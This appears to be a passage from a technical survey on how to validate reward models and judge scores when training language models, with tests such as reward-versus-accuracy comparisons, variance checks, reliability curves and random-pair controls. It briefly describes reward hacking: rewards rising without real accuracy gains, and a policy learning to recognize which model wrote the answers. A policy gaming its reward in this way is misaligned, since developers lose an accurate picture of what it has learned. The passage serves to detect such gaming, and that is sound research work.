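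This test needs repeating during training because the covariance can turn negative as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge model's confidence as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B and compared the reward with the answer key for all 25,600 answers in each run. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between the two stayed flat. If the reward had risen without a rise in accuracy, that would have been a reason to stop training.

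DPO's training statistics can't replace this comparison. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* tracked how often and by how much the implicit reward favored the chosen answer. When a single pair of models had written all the answers, both numbers could rise without a matching improvement in the policy, probably because the policy was learning to recognize the two models.

The next test measures the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt. If the scores barely vary, the policy has little to learn from, however accurate they are. Razin and colleagues showed, in theory and in experiments, that low reward variance slows RLHF. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a better reward only partly led to a better policy because some groups of answers gave almost no usable signal under either reward. With a judge model, scoring some answers twice should also help, though this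 is an inference. If two scores for the same answer differ as much as scores for different answers, the spread is mostly noise.

A reliability curve plots the predicted and observed frequencies for each bin used to compute the expected calibration error. It shows at which confidence levels the score is overconfident. It matters most for methods that use the size of a preference, such as RLHF and DPO with soft labels.

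There is little evidence that this curve predicts how good the policy will be. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, calibration error had rank correlations of only 0.17 with best-of-several results and 0.06 with PPO results. However, picking the best answer depends only on the order of the scores, and their PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the scale of the scores mattered less than usual. *SWE-RM* (2025), on a reward model for software engineering, argues that calibration error makes reinforcement learning updates biased and noisier, and that a calibrated score introduces no systematic bias. But a score can be calibrated even if it doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

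*Calibrated Decision Rewards* shows that a reward can stay well calibrated during training. Its reward had a calibration error of 0.074 on the policy's changing answers, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. It is reasonable to use the calibration curve to adjust $\beta$ or soft labels, but not to choose between scores that differ in accuracy.

A composite score needs a separate test of whether each criterion favors answers that better meet the goal. Among pairs that differ on a criterion, the test measures the share in which the better answer scores higher on it. A share near one half suggests the criterion mainly adds noise, and a lower share suggests it works against the goal. Roy and colleagues' filter for rubric criteria uses this idea, but the evidence for it comes from judges, not from trained policies. Audit collapse adds a separate requirement that the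 checker for each criterion be tested against labels for that criterion and examples that violate it.

A random-pair control detects improvement that has nothing to do with the score. For DPO, the control keeps the same pairs but picks the chosen answer in each pair at random. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) included this kind of control, using randomly ordered pairs of correct answers. For reinforcement learning, the paper suggests shuffling the scores among comparable answers to the same prompt, which preserves their average, spread and ties. Drawing scores independently at random would change the spread as well as the ranking.

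The control has to start from the same policy as the real run. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo 2 trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, but one gained more on average. That checkpoint's gains also varied more, so a single control run may be misleading. These results and the clinical-summary experiment directly support running the control.

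A final test is to train a policy on each important criterion alone, with everything else unchanged. If the composite score doesn't beat the best of these policies on the trusted measure, combining the criteria has not helped. In the rocket-engine experiment, for example, ranking by mass alone beat the equal-weight sum. Small training runs can save compute, but they should use the policy the developers intend to train, because the InternLM reward model would have passed a trial on OLMo and then ruined a Llama policy of about the same size.
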